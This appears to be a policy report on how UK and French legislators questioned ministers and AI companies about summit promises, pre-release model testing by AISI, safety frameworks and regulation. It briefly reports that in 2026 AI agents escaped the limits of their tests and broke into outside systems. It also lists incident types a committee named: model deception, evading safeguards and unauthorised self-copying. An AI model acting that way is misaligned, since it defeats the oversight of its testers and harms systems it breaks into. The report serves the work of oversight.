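He could also have looked up the answer about China. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) does not include China in its list of countries. The day before the debate, MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) had reported that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement. Bryant could then have asked why China did not sign and what the government was doing about it.

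Bhatti's account made it easy to miss the difference between attending the summit and agreeing to its statement. He spoke of ministers from "more than 28 nations" whose discussions had led to it, while the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* counted 27 nations that had committed to it. Mark Logan, a Conservative, mentioned that a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and asked about keeping China involved. Bhatti said it was important for China "to be in the room". Zhipu's signature was an achievement, but it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

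He was also inconsistent about the thresholds. In his opening statement, he said that countries had agreed to "develop shared risk thresholds", then that they had agreed to "set" them, and finally that they would develop proposals for discussion before the Paris summit. Only the last of these is close to what ministers signed. In his reply to Logan, he said that thresholds would be "divined at the AI action summit in France", probably meaning "defined". By then he was talking about the companies' thresholds, but he had earlier told the House that each company would publish its own before the summit. His reply was muddled, but it was the easiest answer of the day to check because he volunteered a deadline for the thresholds.

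Kirsty Blackman, of the Scottish National Party, said that the country had waited thirty years for an online safety law and asked Bhatti to promise that AI regulation would not take as long. He declined to make a commitment that day and said that attendance in Seoul had been "really good".

### The French hearing after Paris

The French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee questioned Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, on 18 March 2025, five weeks after the Paris summit. It had heard from Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy, the week before the summit.

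According to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), Chappaz called the summit an immense success. She mentioned €109 billion of private investment in French computing infrastructure, a coalition to reduce AI's environmental impact, and a new foundation, Current AI, with an initial €400 million for public-interest projects. She also said countries had signed a joint declaration aimed at controlling the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. The Paris statement sets no common rules of this kind, but no deputy asked her which areas she meant.

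Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the hearing, asked how Chappaz interpreted the British and American refusals to sign. In the same speech, Saint-Paul suggested that the Americans wanted to keep their lead at any cost and that the British wanted room to make progress of their own. Chappaz therefore didn't need to offer an explanation, and she gave no reason for either refusal. She said that Britain had taken a large part in the preparations and that France hoped to win it over.

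No one corrected even a mistake about how many countries had signed. Saint-Paul put the number at about sixty, close to the 58 on the official list. Céline Calvez, a deputy from the president's party, then said it was more than a hundred. Chappaz's long reply to Calvez was about AI and culture.

Christelle D'Intorni, from a small right-wing party, asked what resources Inesia, the new French institute for AI evaluation and security, would have, and whether it would be just a small observatory. Chappaz replied that the government had pooled the efforts of existing bodies, such as the national computer science institute, to avoid the cost of creating another one. She did not say how many people would work on evaluation or how much money they would have. Her answer suggests there was little new funding. A follow-up question could have confirmed this, but most deputies spoke only once.

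In the same reply, Chappaz volunteered that ministers would publish, in June at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, a roadmap for using AI in their departments. This was the easiest promise in the hearing to check, but it concerned French public services rather than the summit's international promises.

Deputies spent much of their time on other matters, such as farming, the oceans and cyber attacks on hospitals. None asked what had happened to the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. Chappaz said that safety had been at the heart of the summit even though the word was no longer in its title. But UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration ‘not strong enough’ says Lovelace Institute* (2025) had reported a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, that the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits". A deputy could have tested Chappaz's claim by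 asking her to name one new safety commitment. She might have named Inesia, which France created on the eve of the summit, but its budget would then have mattered more.

### Britain's reasons for not signing in Paris

The British government explained its refusal to sign the declaration on the last day of the summit, 11 February 2025, and had added very little by late July. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, was less specific, telling Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". In LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was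 ‘based on what’s best’* (2025), another minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was simply following the United States.

Members of both Houses then asked for more detail. A peer asked in a written question whether the government planned to suggest amendments to the statement. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated Downing Street's two reasons almost word for word and did not mention amendments in his answer, which UK Parliament published on 26 February. An MP asked how the refusal might affect Britain's reputation. Clark did not assess this in a reply that UK Parliament published on 7 March, but did give new information. Clark said that Britain had worked hard to agree the text but had failed "to reach agreement on all parts", and that it had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effect on the workforce. Members could look up those agreements,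 and they could infer from the reply that British negotiators had proposed changes and that other countries had rejected some of them.

According to Hansard (2025), Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked on 29 April "which words the Government wanted removing" from the statement. This was the best question asked about Paris in either parliament, because a proper answer would have listed phrases that anyone could compare with the published text to judge whether the objections were serious. Minutes earlier, her colleague Lord Clement-Jones had asked whether Britain was "going backwards", and Vallance had assured him that it was not. He could not answer Kramer with an assurance, so he promised to write to her with "the precise details".

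The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked on 7 July why the government had refused to sign. He asked during questions about AI and the news media, so a culture minister, Baroness Twycross, responded. She talked about the government's work to protect existing rights and then offered to write to him (Hansard, 2025).

In her letter of 24 July, Twycross (2025) repeated the two reasons Downing Street had given more than five months earlier and did not identify any phrase that Britain had objected to. If Vallance had sent Kramer the precise details by then, they had not reached Effingham. Twycross promised to place her letter in the libraries of both Houses for other members to read, and they could ask for Vallance's letter to Kramer to be placed there too.

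The government may have had good reasons for its decision. The Paris statement dealt with safety mainly by welcoming earlier work, so a government that cared most about security could reasonably have wanted more. There is also a diplomatic case for keeping quiet about drafts, because other countries negotiate more freely when they expect confidentiality. But the government made its decision harder to defend a year later by endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which contained even less about safety. Members could ask how that declaration met the government's standard when the Paris statement had not.

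### After New Delhi

MPs and peers had an early chance to question a minister about the New Delhi summit on 25 February 2026, four days after it ended. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had just flown back from India when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. The session was part of an inquiry into regulation, so it also covered gaps in existing law and a Council of Europe convention, among other subjects. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a transcript of the session that neither the members nor Narayan had yet had the chance to correct. Only one member, Lord Rook, asked about the summit in any detail.

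Rook praised Britain's leadership at Bletchley, then asked where the international conversation stood and whether Britain still had a leading role in it. These questions were so broad that almost any answer would have satisfied them. Narayan said that the conversation had moved away from abstract, long-term questions and towards "the lived experience of people now", which he called "a very helpful shift". His examples were small AI models that run on people's own devices, and talks with other governments about child safety and violence against women and girls. He said that Bletchley had been a "very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, whereas 250,000 had attended the summit in India.

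The 2023 transcript contradicts part of this. Clifford told MPs that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because he expected much more powerful models within a year. He also described a presentation on bias and social harms, one of several that the AI Safety Institute gave at Bletchley. The institute had found that a model gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Nobody on the committee raised this evidence with Narayan.

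Narayan had a point, because harms such as online abuse already affect many people and a human rights committee had good reason to welcome more attention to them. But governments can address those harms without neglecting the more severe risks that Narayan was pleased to hear less about, such as the loss of control that AISI warned Burnham of nine months later.

Rook's second, harder question was whether Britain was still working with other countries on AI safety. He had heard rumours that its eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was reducing its cooperation with them. Narayan called the United States a key ally, and said he had also spent time in South Korea and India and had met ministers from Australia, France and Norway while in New Delhi. Rook could check that these meetings took place, but they do not show whether the deal affected cooperation. Narayan also mentioned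 a fund for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The fund was better evidence of cooperation because Britain runs it with partner countries.

The minister could easily avoid answering the question because it relied on a rumour. Rook could have asked whether the deal, or any draft of it, limited what AISI could share with institutes in other countries. He could also have asked which models AISI had tested jointly with countries other than the United States in the past year. To answer either question, the minister would have had to give a fact or admit that he did not know it.

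The committee was better at setting deadlines on other subjects. Narayan had promised to write about several points he could not answer, none of them about the summit, and Lord Alton, the chair, asked for his letter "in the next week or so" because members needed it for their report.

### Timing, attendance and dates

The British sessions took place six days after the Bletchley summit, one day after Seoul and four days after New Delhi. In 2023 the committee met the day before the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, reported to the Commons (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Members could compare Clifford's evidence with the summit's published texts but not with a minister's report to Parliament, and none of the promises was due yet.

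The committee had good reason to hurry, because Clifford was leaving government two days later. He ended his evidence by apologising that he had to catch a train to hand over to the French negotiators. A committee can solve this problem by holding two sessions. In the first, within days of the summit, it can ask the negotiators what they agreed and what they left out, while they are still available and remember the details. In the second, it can question the minister after the first deadlines have passed. After Bletchley, for example, a session in the spring of 2024 could have established which new models the companies had submitted for testing.

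Members also tended to accept attendance as an achievement. It has some value, since a country that stays away is unlikely to agree to anything, and China's presence at Bletchley was a diplomatic success. But China attended in Seoul and did not sign the ministers' statement, and the crowd of 250,000 people in New Delhi is not evidence of what governments promised there. When a minister says that a country or company took part, members can then ask what it signed.

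Members most often failed to ask for dates. Nobody asked when Britain would finish negotiating access to the companies' models, when Inesia would have its own staff or when Kramer would receive her letter. Without a date, a minister can say for years that work is continuing. Members also have to follow up when a date has passed. Bhatti had told the Commons that thresholds would arrive with the Paris summit, but they did not. Clement-Jones, Kramer and Effingham all questioned ministers about Paris in the following months, but none asked what had happened to the thresholds. In July 2025, an MP asked how the government would make companies honour their Seoul commitments. In the answer that UK Parliament published, Clark said that the government expected them to "stand by their agreements", and gave no date.

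## Checking whether AI companies keep their summit promises

Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a safety framework. It is harder to check whether the company let a government test a new model before release, because often only the company and the testers know. Ten developers agreed to such tests at Bletchley in November 2023, and members of the UK Parliament have asked about the agreement ever since. Three years later, they know that several companies have given AISI early access to particular models, but not whether any company has done so for every new model.

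Under the agreement, governments and companies planned to test new models before and after release, but they did not say how long testers would have or what would happen if they found something alarming. A company could hand over a model the day before its launch and plausibly claim to have kept its word. It could also withdraw from the agreement, as Clifford admitted to MPs within a week of the summit.

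### What the government claimed in December 2023

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December 2023, five weeks after Clifford. She called the testing agreement a "landmark" at least three times and used it to explain why the government had no AI bill. She said that a law takes about a year to pass and the next models would come out within six months, so the government had needed something quicker. This was a reasonable case for a stopgap, but if the companies did not cooperate, the country would have neither tests nor a law.

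Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the testing had begun. Donelan first said yes, then explained that AISI had evaluated some older models but none of the next generation, because those were not ready. This answer was useful because members learned that the promise was not yet due and, from her six-month estimate, roughly when to ask again. Donelan also invited the committee to watch AISI's demonstrations in private in the new year.

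Donelan was less careful when Graham Stringer, also Labour, passed on a warning from Harvard academics that the people who controlled the technology companies had little regard for democracy. She rejected this, saying "the proof is in the pudding", since the companies had signed up to testing and had published their safety policies when she asked them to. The published policies were real evidence because anyone could read them, but signing the testing agreement showed only that the companies were willing to make a promise. Greg Clark, the chair, said that the companies "would say that, wouldn't they?" and asked whether she was aware of the risk that large firms would try to block smaller ones.

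Long Bailey also asked about the testers' independence. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the institute, had agreed to sell all his holdings in companies related to its work. Sarah Munby, the department's top official, said she had gone through every line of his portfolio with him, but that the department would not normally publish a declaration of interests for the institute's leaders. "We just have to take your word for it," Long Bailey said. Munby replied that the process usually worked this way in government. Members also have to rely on what the government and the companies choose to tell them about the tests.

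### The demand for names

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on AI governance on 28 May 2024, just before Donelan's six months ended. By then members had heard suggestions that AISI could not get access to some unreleased models. According to Computer Weekly, the committee was "concerned" and wrote that "if true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". The committee had not established that any company had refused access, and it did not claim in its report that one had.

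The committee asked the government to confirm which models AISI had tested before release, describe the tests, summarise the results and say whether the developers had changed anything in response. In the press release carried by wired-gov, it also called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access and report their reasons. It described such a refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. Naming developers was sensible, since embarrassment was the only penalty available, but a company could still have argued that it had never promised access to every model.

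The committee had to address the next government because of the general election. Parliament dissolved two days after the report came out, Clark left the Commons, and Labour won in July. The new government's reply was published on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025), more than seven months after the report rather than the usual two months. By then, the models that had worried members in the spring of 2024 had been on the market for months, so naming a company could no longer affect their release. The ministers who replied had not negotiated the agreement, and the reply went to a new committee chaired by Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP.

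Some better evidence had meanwhile appeared in November and December 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart published reports on their pre-release tests of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The reports showed that two of the companies had each given early access to at least one model, but not what had happened with all the other models or whether any company had previously refused the testers access.

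### Written answers in 2025 and 2026

Members next tried written questions. In July 2025, Feryal Clark answered one about the Seoul commitments, telling UK Parliament that she expected companies to stand by them and that AISI had "ongoing discussions" with all major developers about putting their safety frameworks into practice. She did not say which developers counted as major or whether any signatory had fallen behind. The next day, she answered a question about making pre-deployment testing compulsory by promising AI legislation, according to UK Parliament.

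In October 2025 Narayan, by then the minister for AI, gave members a number for the first time in these answers. AISI had tested "over 30 models" since November 2023, he said in a reply published by UK Parliament. Members could learn little from this about whether companies had kept their promise. Narayan said in the same answer that AISI tests models both before and after release, so members could not tell how many it had tested before release. They also had no figure for how many models the companies had released in that time. Testing 30 would be impressive if the companies had released 35, but much less so if they had released 100. The question had asked Narayan to assess how compulsory testing would affect the risk to the public, and he did not.

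Two other answers gave the same count and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies. In both, the government told UK Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". If so, the agreement is doing some good, because testers are finding problems while developers can still fix them. A single example would have made the claim much more convincing. The minister could have described a safeguard that a company strengthened after a test, without explaining how to get around it.

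The best question came on 2 January 2026. The member noted that Google DeepMind was publicly known to have given AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Narayan, could have answered yes or no for each company. Instead, he told the UK Parliament that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

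His refusal was at least clear, so members knew they would need another route. But the government did not stick to the policy for long. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to UK Parliament. In July, Narayan himself told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI already had early access to the main recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. Later in the year a Cabinet Office spokesperson, defending Britain's record on AI security, said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

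So the government will confirm that a company gave access when the news reflects well on everyone involved. None of these statements mentions xAI or Meta, although both took part in the agreement at Bletchley and the January question named them. The two companies may have given access without any minister saying so. A committee could ask them directly, since the government's reasons for silence do not prevent them from answering.

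The table compares the committee's requests of May 2024 with these later statements.

| What the committee asked for | What the government said from July 2025 to autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which models AISI tested before release | Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra by name; otherwise only the companies |
| What the tests involved | AISI assesses models' safeguards and suggests improvements |
| What AISI found | Capabilities are rising; AISI publishes results where possible |
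| Whether developers changed their models | Yes, but with no examples |
| Which developers refused access, and why | Nothing |

### The letters of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from more than one developer escaped the limits of their tests and broke into outside systems. The Bletchley agreement was little help because it concerned government tests of new models and did not oblige developers to report accidents during their own testing. Two Commons committees then began sending letters.

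Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what developers had to report after an incident like this and whether he thought the requirements were adequate. She also asked how confident the government was in the companies' own testing and whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. She gave him two weeks to reply and said she would publish his answer. The question about reporting was the hardest to evade, because a minister would have to cite a rule or admit there was none.

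In the same letter, Onwurah raised a concern about Clifford, who had described the testing agreement to MPs in 2023. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest, but did not suggest that he had done anything improper at Bletchley. The job means that one of the people who know most about what the companies promised now works for one of those companies, and a committee that calls him again should bear that in mind.

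AISI itself was slow to meet MPs. In a letter of 7 September to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and had heard nothing definite until that week. As a public body, the institute could have met members in private, even though its dependence on companies' goodwill gives it reason to be cautious in public.

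Byrne, the committee's chair, also wrote to Narayan about the government's plans for regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, on 23 September, confirming that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing an article he had written for the Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could mean anything from a new law to no change. Byrne might have learned more by asking what the government would need to see before intervening.

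The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, as it had become, had published possible questions with its invitations to the four developers a day earlier. Some were about the testing promise. Members might ask whether companies should decide for themselves when a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require tests before release. They might also ask whether the companies accepted compulsory reporting of serious incidents. The committee's examples were deception by a model, ways around its safeguards, unauthorised copying of itself, and signs that people were losing control of it. These examples make the question much harder to dodge, because a company can easily agree to report "serious incidents" if it also decides what is serious.

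### The hearing of 13 October 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists eleven witnesses in three panels, which started an hour apart.

| Panel | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, all researchers |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind) and Rob Sherman (Meta) |
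| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office) and Alexandra Jones (business department) |

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly as it tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. He told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", according to Koopman (2026) in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He also said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that OpenAI had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance within the company to calling its technology dangerous.

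The claim about unpublished research matters most for checking promises because outsiders judge the companies largely by what they publish. If a company holds back its more worrying findings, its public documents will look better than its conduct. However, Adler left in late 2024 and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since then, and both men were describing only one company. In Koopman's account, neither said OpenAI had refused to let AISI test a model. MPs could use their testimony to decide what to ask OpenAI, but not to establish whether the company had kept its promise.

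The four companies then answered questions together for about an hour. In the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement the next day, Byrne said that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He was launching a new inquiry and had reason to make the problem sound urgent. But if the companies do disagree, that is useful to know, because a minister could not then claim that the industry as a whole supports or opposes compulsory testing.

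An hour gave the four companies only about fifteen minutes each. At least three of the witnesses worked in policy, and people in those jobs can say what a company thinks of a proposed law but may not know what happened when AISI tested a particular model. A committee that wants to check a promise could ask each company to bring the person who decides whether a model is ready for release. It could also send factual questions in advance, ask for written answers, and use the hearing to ask about anything they left out.

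According to Byrne, senior officials on the last panel admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This went further than a letter three weeks earlier in which the minister, Narayan, had written that every option was under consideration.

To address the lack of follow-up, the committee has since opened an inquiry with no end date, and plans to track commitments and return to questions that witnesses have not answered. No committee did this for the testing agreement after the 2024 election, when the members who had asked for names left or moved on.

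In its November report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Such disagreements had received little attention before. Even if every company gave AISI full access to every model, a developer could read the institute's warnings and release the model anyway. The committee therefore proposed legal powers instead of a stronger voluntary commitment.

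### An evaluator's report with parts missing

In December 2026 the committee tested how much information an AI company would give it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had studied how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents, then redacted parts of the report before publication. Byrne wrote on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report.

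Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing parts were commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White did summarise the findings. METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Anthropic broadly agreed. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

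Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reason for withholding it reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

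Byrne has the better argument on this point. White is concerned about what competitors might learn, but they would learn nothing from a document the committee kept to itself. Anthropic could reply that leaks happen, and that eleven MPs and their staff are harder to trust with a secret than one evaluator under contract. The committee could address this by letting members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

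If Anthropic refuses again, the committee may try using its power to send for papers. This power is weak against documents held abroad, but in November 2018 a Commons committee used it to obtain internal Facebook documents from the head of another American firm, who had them with him on a visit to London. Anthropic has staff in Britain, though the unredacted report may not be there. It would also be awkward for the company to withhold evidence about how fast it is going while asking for a speed limit. White wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to "pace the frontier" and had just proposed principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

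### How researchers score the companies

Outside researchers have tried to measure how well companies keep voluntary promises. The best-known attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), covers eight commitments that 16 companies made, starting in July 2023, several months before the Bletchley summit. Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into specific criteria, searched for public evidence that each company had met them, and expressed the results as percentages.

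The average score was a little over 50 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, so the findings do not establish that eleven companies leave their models unguarded. A company could also raise its score by publishing more without changing how it works. The scores are therefore a good measure of whether the public can check a promise, but a weaker measure of whether the company has kept it. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

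The nearest equivalent for Seoul is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Most companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or what capabilities would make them pause development.

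These grades measure a document against a standard that the companies never agreed to meet, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. A high score would not prove that it follows its own framework either. The missing pause thresholds are more serious, because a framework is supposed to explain when the developer would hold a model back. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and the researchers graded twelve frameworks, so a committee could start by asking the other eight companies where to find theirs.

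Neither method works well for the Bletchley testing agreement. Researchers can read a framework or a security policy, but they can't tell whether a company sent its latest model to AISI unless someone announces it. A legislative committee can question both the company and AISI and compare their answers.

### Secrecy and disclosure

The government has three good reasons to keep some of this confidential. First, AISI looks for ways to make models do dangerous things, and publishing them before the developer has fixed the problem would help people misuse the model. Second, naming an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans. Third, companies can stop cooperating whenever they like. A company that ministers criticised in public might give AISI less access next time, which would make the public less safe.

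But without names, a company faces no consequences for refusing access and gets little credit for cooperating, which over time rewards the least cooperative developers. The fear of losing access also shows how weak the promise is, since a firmly committed company would not withdraw because a minister truthfully reported that it had not let AISI test a model.

The reasons for secrecy apply mostly to what AISI finds, and much less to whether it had access. Once a model is on sale, confirming that AISI saw it beforehand reveals nothing about its weaknesses. Admitting that it didn't might help an attacker choose which model to try first, but attackers can try every public model anyway. The government has already confirmed access to several models by name without any obvious harm. It can also publish AISI's views quickly when it wants to. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29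 November, and Downing Street put the letter online the next day.

The government could therefore publish a list, perhaps every six months, of the frontier models released in Britain, showing whether AISI had access to each before release. It could share detailed findings with a committee in private, as Donelan offered to do with the demonstrations in 2023. Some companies might object to the list, although it would concern a promise they made in public.

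### What a committee should request

The answers will be easier to compare if the committee sends the same requests to AISI and to each developer, with a date for the reply:

1. **Access:** for each frontier model released in the past year, whether AISI could test it before release, and for how many days.
2. **What AISI tested:** whether it had the finished model, and whether the test covered an agent with tools and network access or only the model underneath. eWeek points out that any legal requirement would have to settle this too.
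3. **Changes:** what AISI asked the developer to fix, what the developer fixed before release, and whether it released a model despite a warning.
4. **Refusals:** which developers refused or limited access, and their reasons, in confidence if necessary.
5. **Safety frameworks:** when each Seoul signatory published its framework, what it has changed since, and whether the framework has ever delayed a model.
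6. **Incidents:** every serious incident in the past year, including those during internal testing, and how long the developer took to tell the government.
7. **Outside evaluations:** the full text of any report that the company redacted, for members to read in private.

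## Weighing regulation against innovation and growth

A committee that finds AI companies breaking their promises may recommend a law. Some witnesses will then argue that the law would damage growth, and others that growth depends on it. Both claims are predictions, and witnesses often make them without giving a figure or naming the rule they have in mind.

The word "regulation" is too broad to be useful here, since it covers both a duty on an American developer to report accidents and planning permission for a data centre in Wales. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that faster planning and permits had supported more than £28 billion of private investment in AI growth zones, the areas chosen for new data centres (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). His evidence suggests that easing planning rules attracts investment, but members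 can't infer anything from it about safety tests.

### The main positions

Opponents of early regulation argue that it deters investment, because companies can launch their products elsewhere, and that a law written for one kind of model may be out of date before it takes effect. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) cites the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles waving a red flag. In a Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker said that Britain "fears impeding growth and points to Europe, where regulation has damaged innovation".

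The Lords committee also gave an example of regulating too late. Seat belts date from 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983. Parliament can make a law less likely to become outdated by setting a general duty and letting a regulator update the details. But investors then know less about what the rules will be in five years.

Supporters argue that safeguards help growth because people will not use AI for anything important unless they trust it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this view in November 2026, after that year's incidents with AI agents. Politicians like the argument because it involves no trade-off between safety and growth. But a small firm choosing bookkeeping software wants to know whether it makes mistakes and where the firm's data goes. Testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon does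 not help with either question. The argument therefore supports rules on reliability and compensation more directly than rules on catastrophic risk, although one serious disaster could put people off AI altogether.

Another worry is that early rules will entrench the largest firms. A company with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. It can also influence the rules, especially if officials depend on its expertise. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where regulators come to serve the firms they oversee. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned the Lords committee against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI businesses. The firm has an interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups, but Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also saw a serious danger of capture.

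Markets can also become concentrated without regulation. In a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had worked for the communications regulator said that, to support innovation, Britain held back from regulating the internet, and that large companies then took over most of it. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which develops open models, told the Lords committee that weak competition policy had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". Parliament could avoid much of the burden on small firms by applying safety rules only to the most capable models, which few small firms can afford to build.

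Finally, some people think certain harms justify limits whatever the economic cost. Nobody asks for an economic assessment before banning AI tools that make images of child sexual abuse. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepts that AI could create growth, but says the government must protect people's rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. The argument for limiting catastrophic risks is that later growth cannot compensate people for an irreversible disaster. It is hard to decide which harms qualify, because campaigners can describe almost any harm as a rights violation or a possible catastrophe. The Lords committee defined a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage.

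### The Lords report of 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and published its report on 2 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. It mainly criticised the government for having "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

To support this, the committee traced how one team of officials changed. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI and encourage businesses to adopt it. By September the taskforce had a new name and focused on risk, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Over the same months, the government disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted growth and adoption.

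The spending figures in the same report weaken the criticism. The institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, while in 2023 the government announced £1.4 billion for a supercomputer and other research computing. Professor Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work was still balanced despite the change in rhetoric. The report surprised observers, according to Tech Monitor, because Britain already had a reputation for regulating AI lightly. The committee showed that ministers were talking more about safety, but it did not show that safety had slowed the country's growth, and there was no AI safety law that could have slowed it.

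Its more original argument was that Britain needed a successful AI industry to lead on safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that works on open models, said that people learn the skills safety testers need by building commercial models. Later events only partly support the argument. Narayan told MPs that by July 2026 Britain was the only country outside the United States whose government could test the leading closed models before release, although none of the three developers he named was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. But he also said that the lack of such companies limited what the government could do.

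The committee devoted a chapter to the dispute over open and closed models, which Clifford said the Bletchley summit had not settled. Open models tend to be cheaper than closed ones, which the developer controls and customers pay to use. Price matters because 60 per cent of the country's 3,170 AI companies are tiny. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology in general but wanted more guardrails on powerful models. Both companies also sell closed models, so they stand to benefit from this advice, though it may still be right.

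The committee refused to back either side. It asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to avoid stifling low-risk open models. This was sensible, but the committee left the hard question of when a model becomes too capable to count as low-risk to a government review.

It made more specific recommendations on regulatory capture. Officials should measure how each new policy affects competition, invite outside criticism and consult publicly on proposed technical standards. People appointed to senior AI roles should confirm publicly within six months that they have dealt with any conflicts of interest. In December 2023, without such confirmation, Long Bailey had to rely on the department's assurances about Ian Hogarth's investments.

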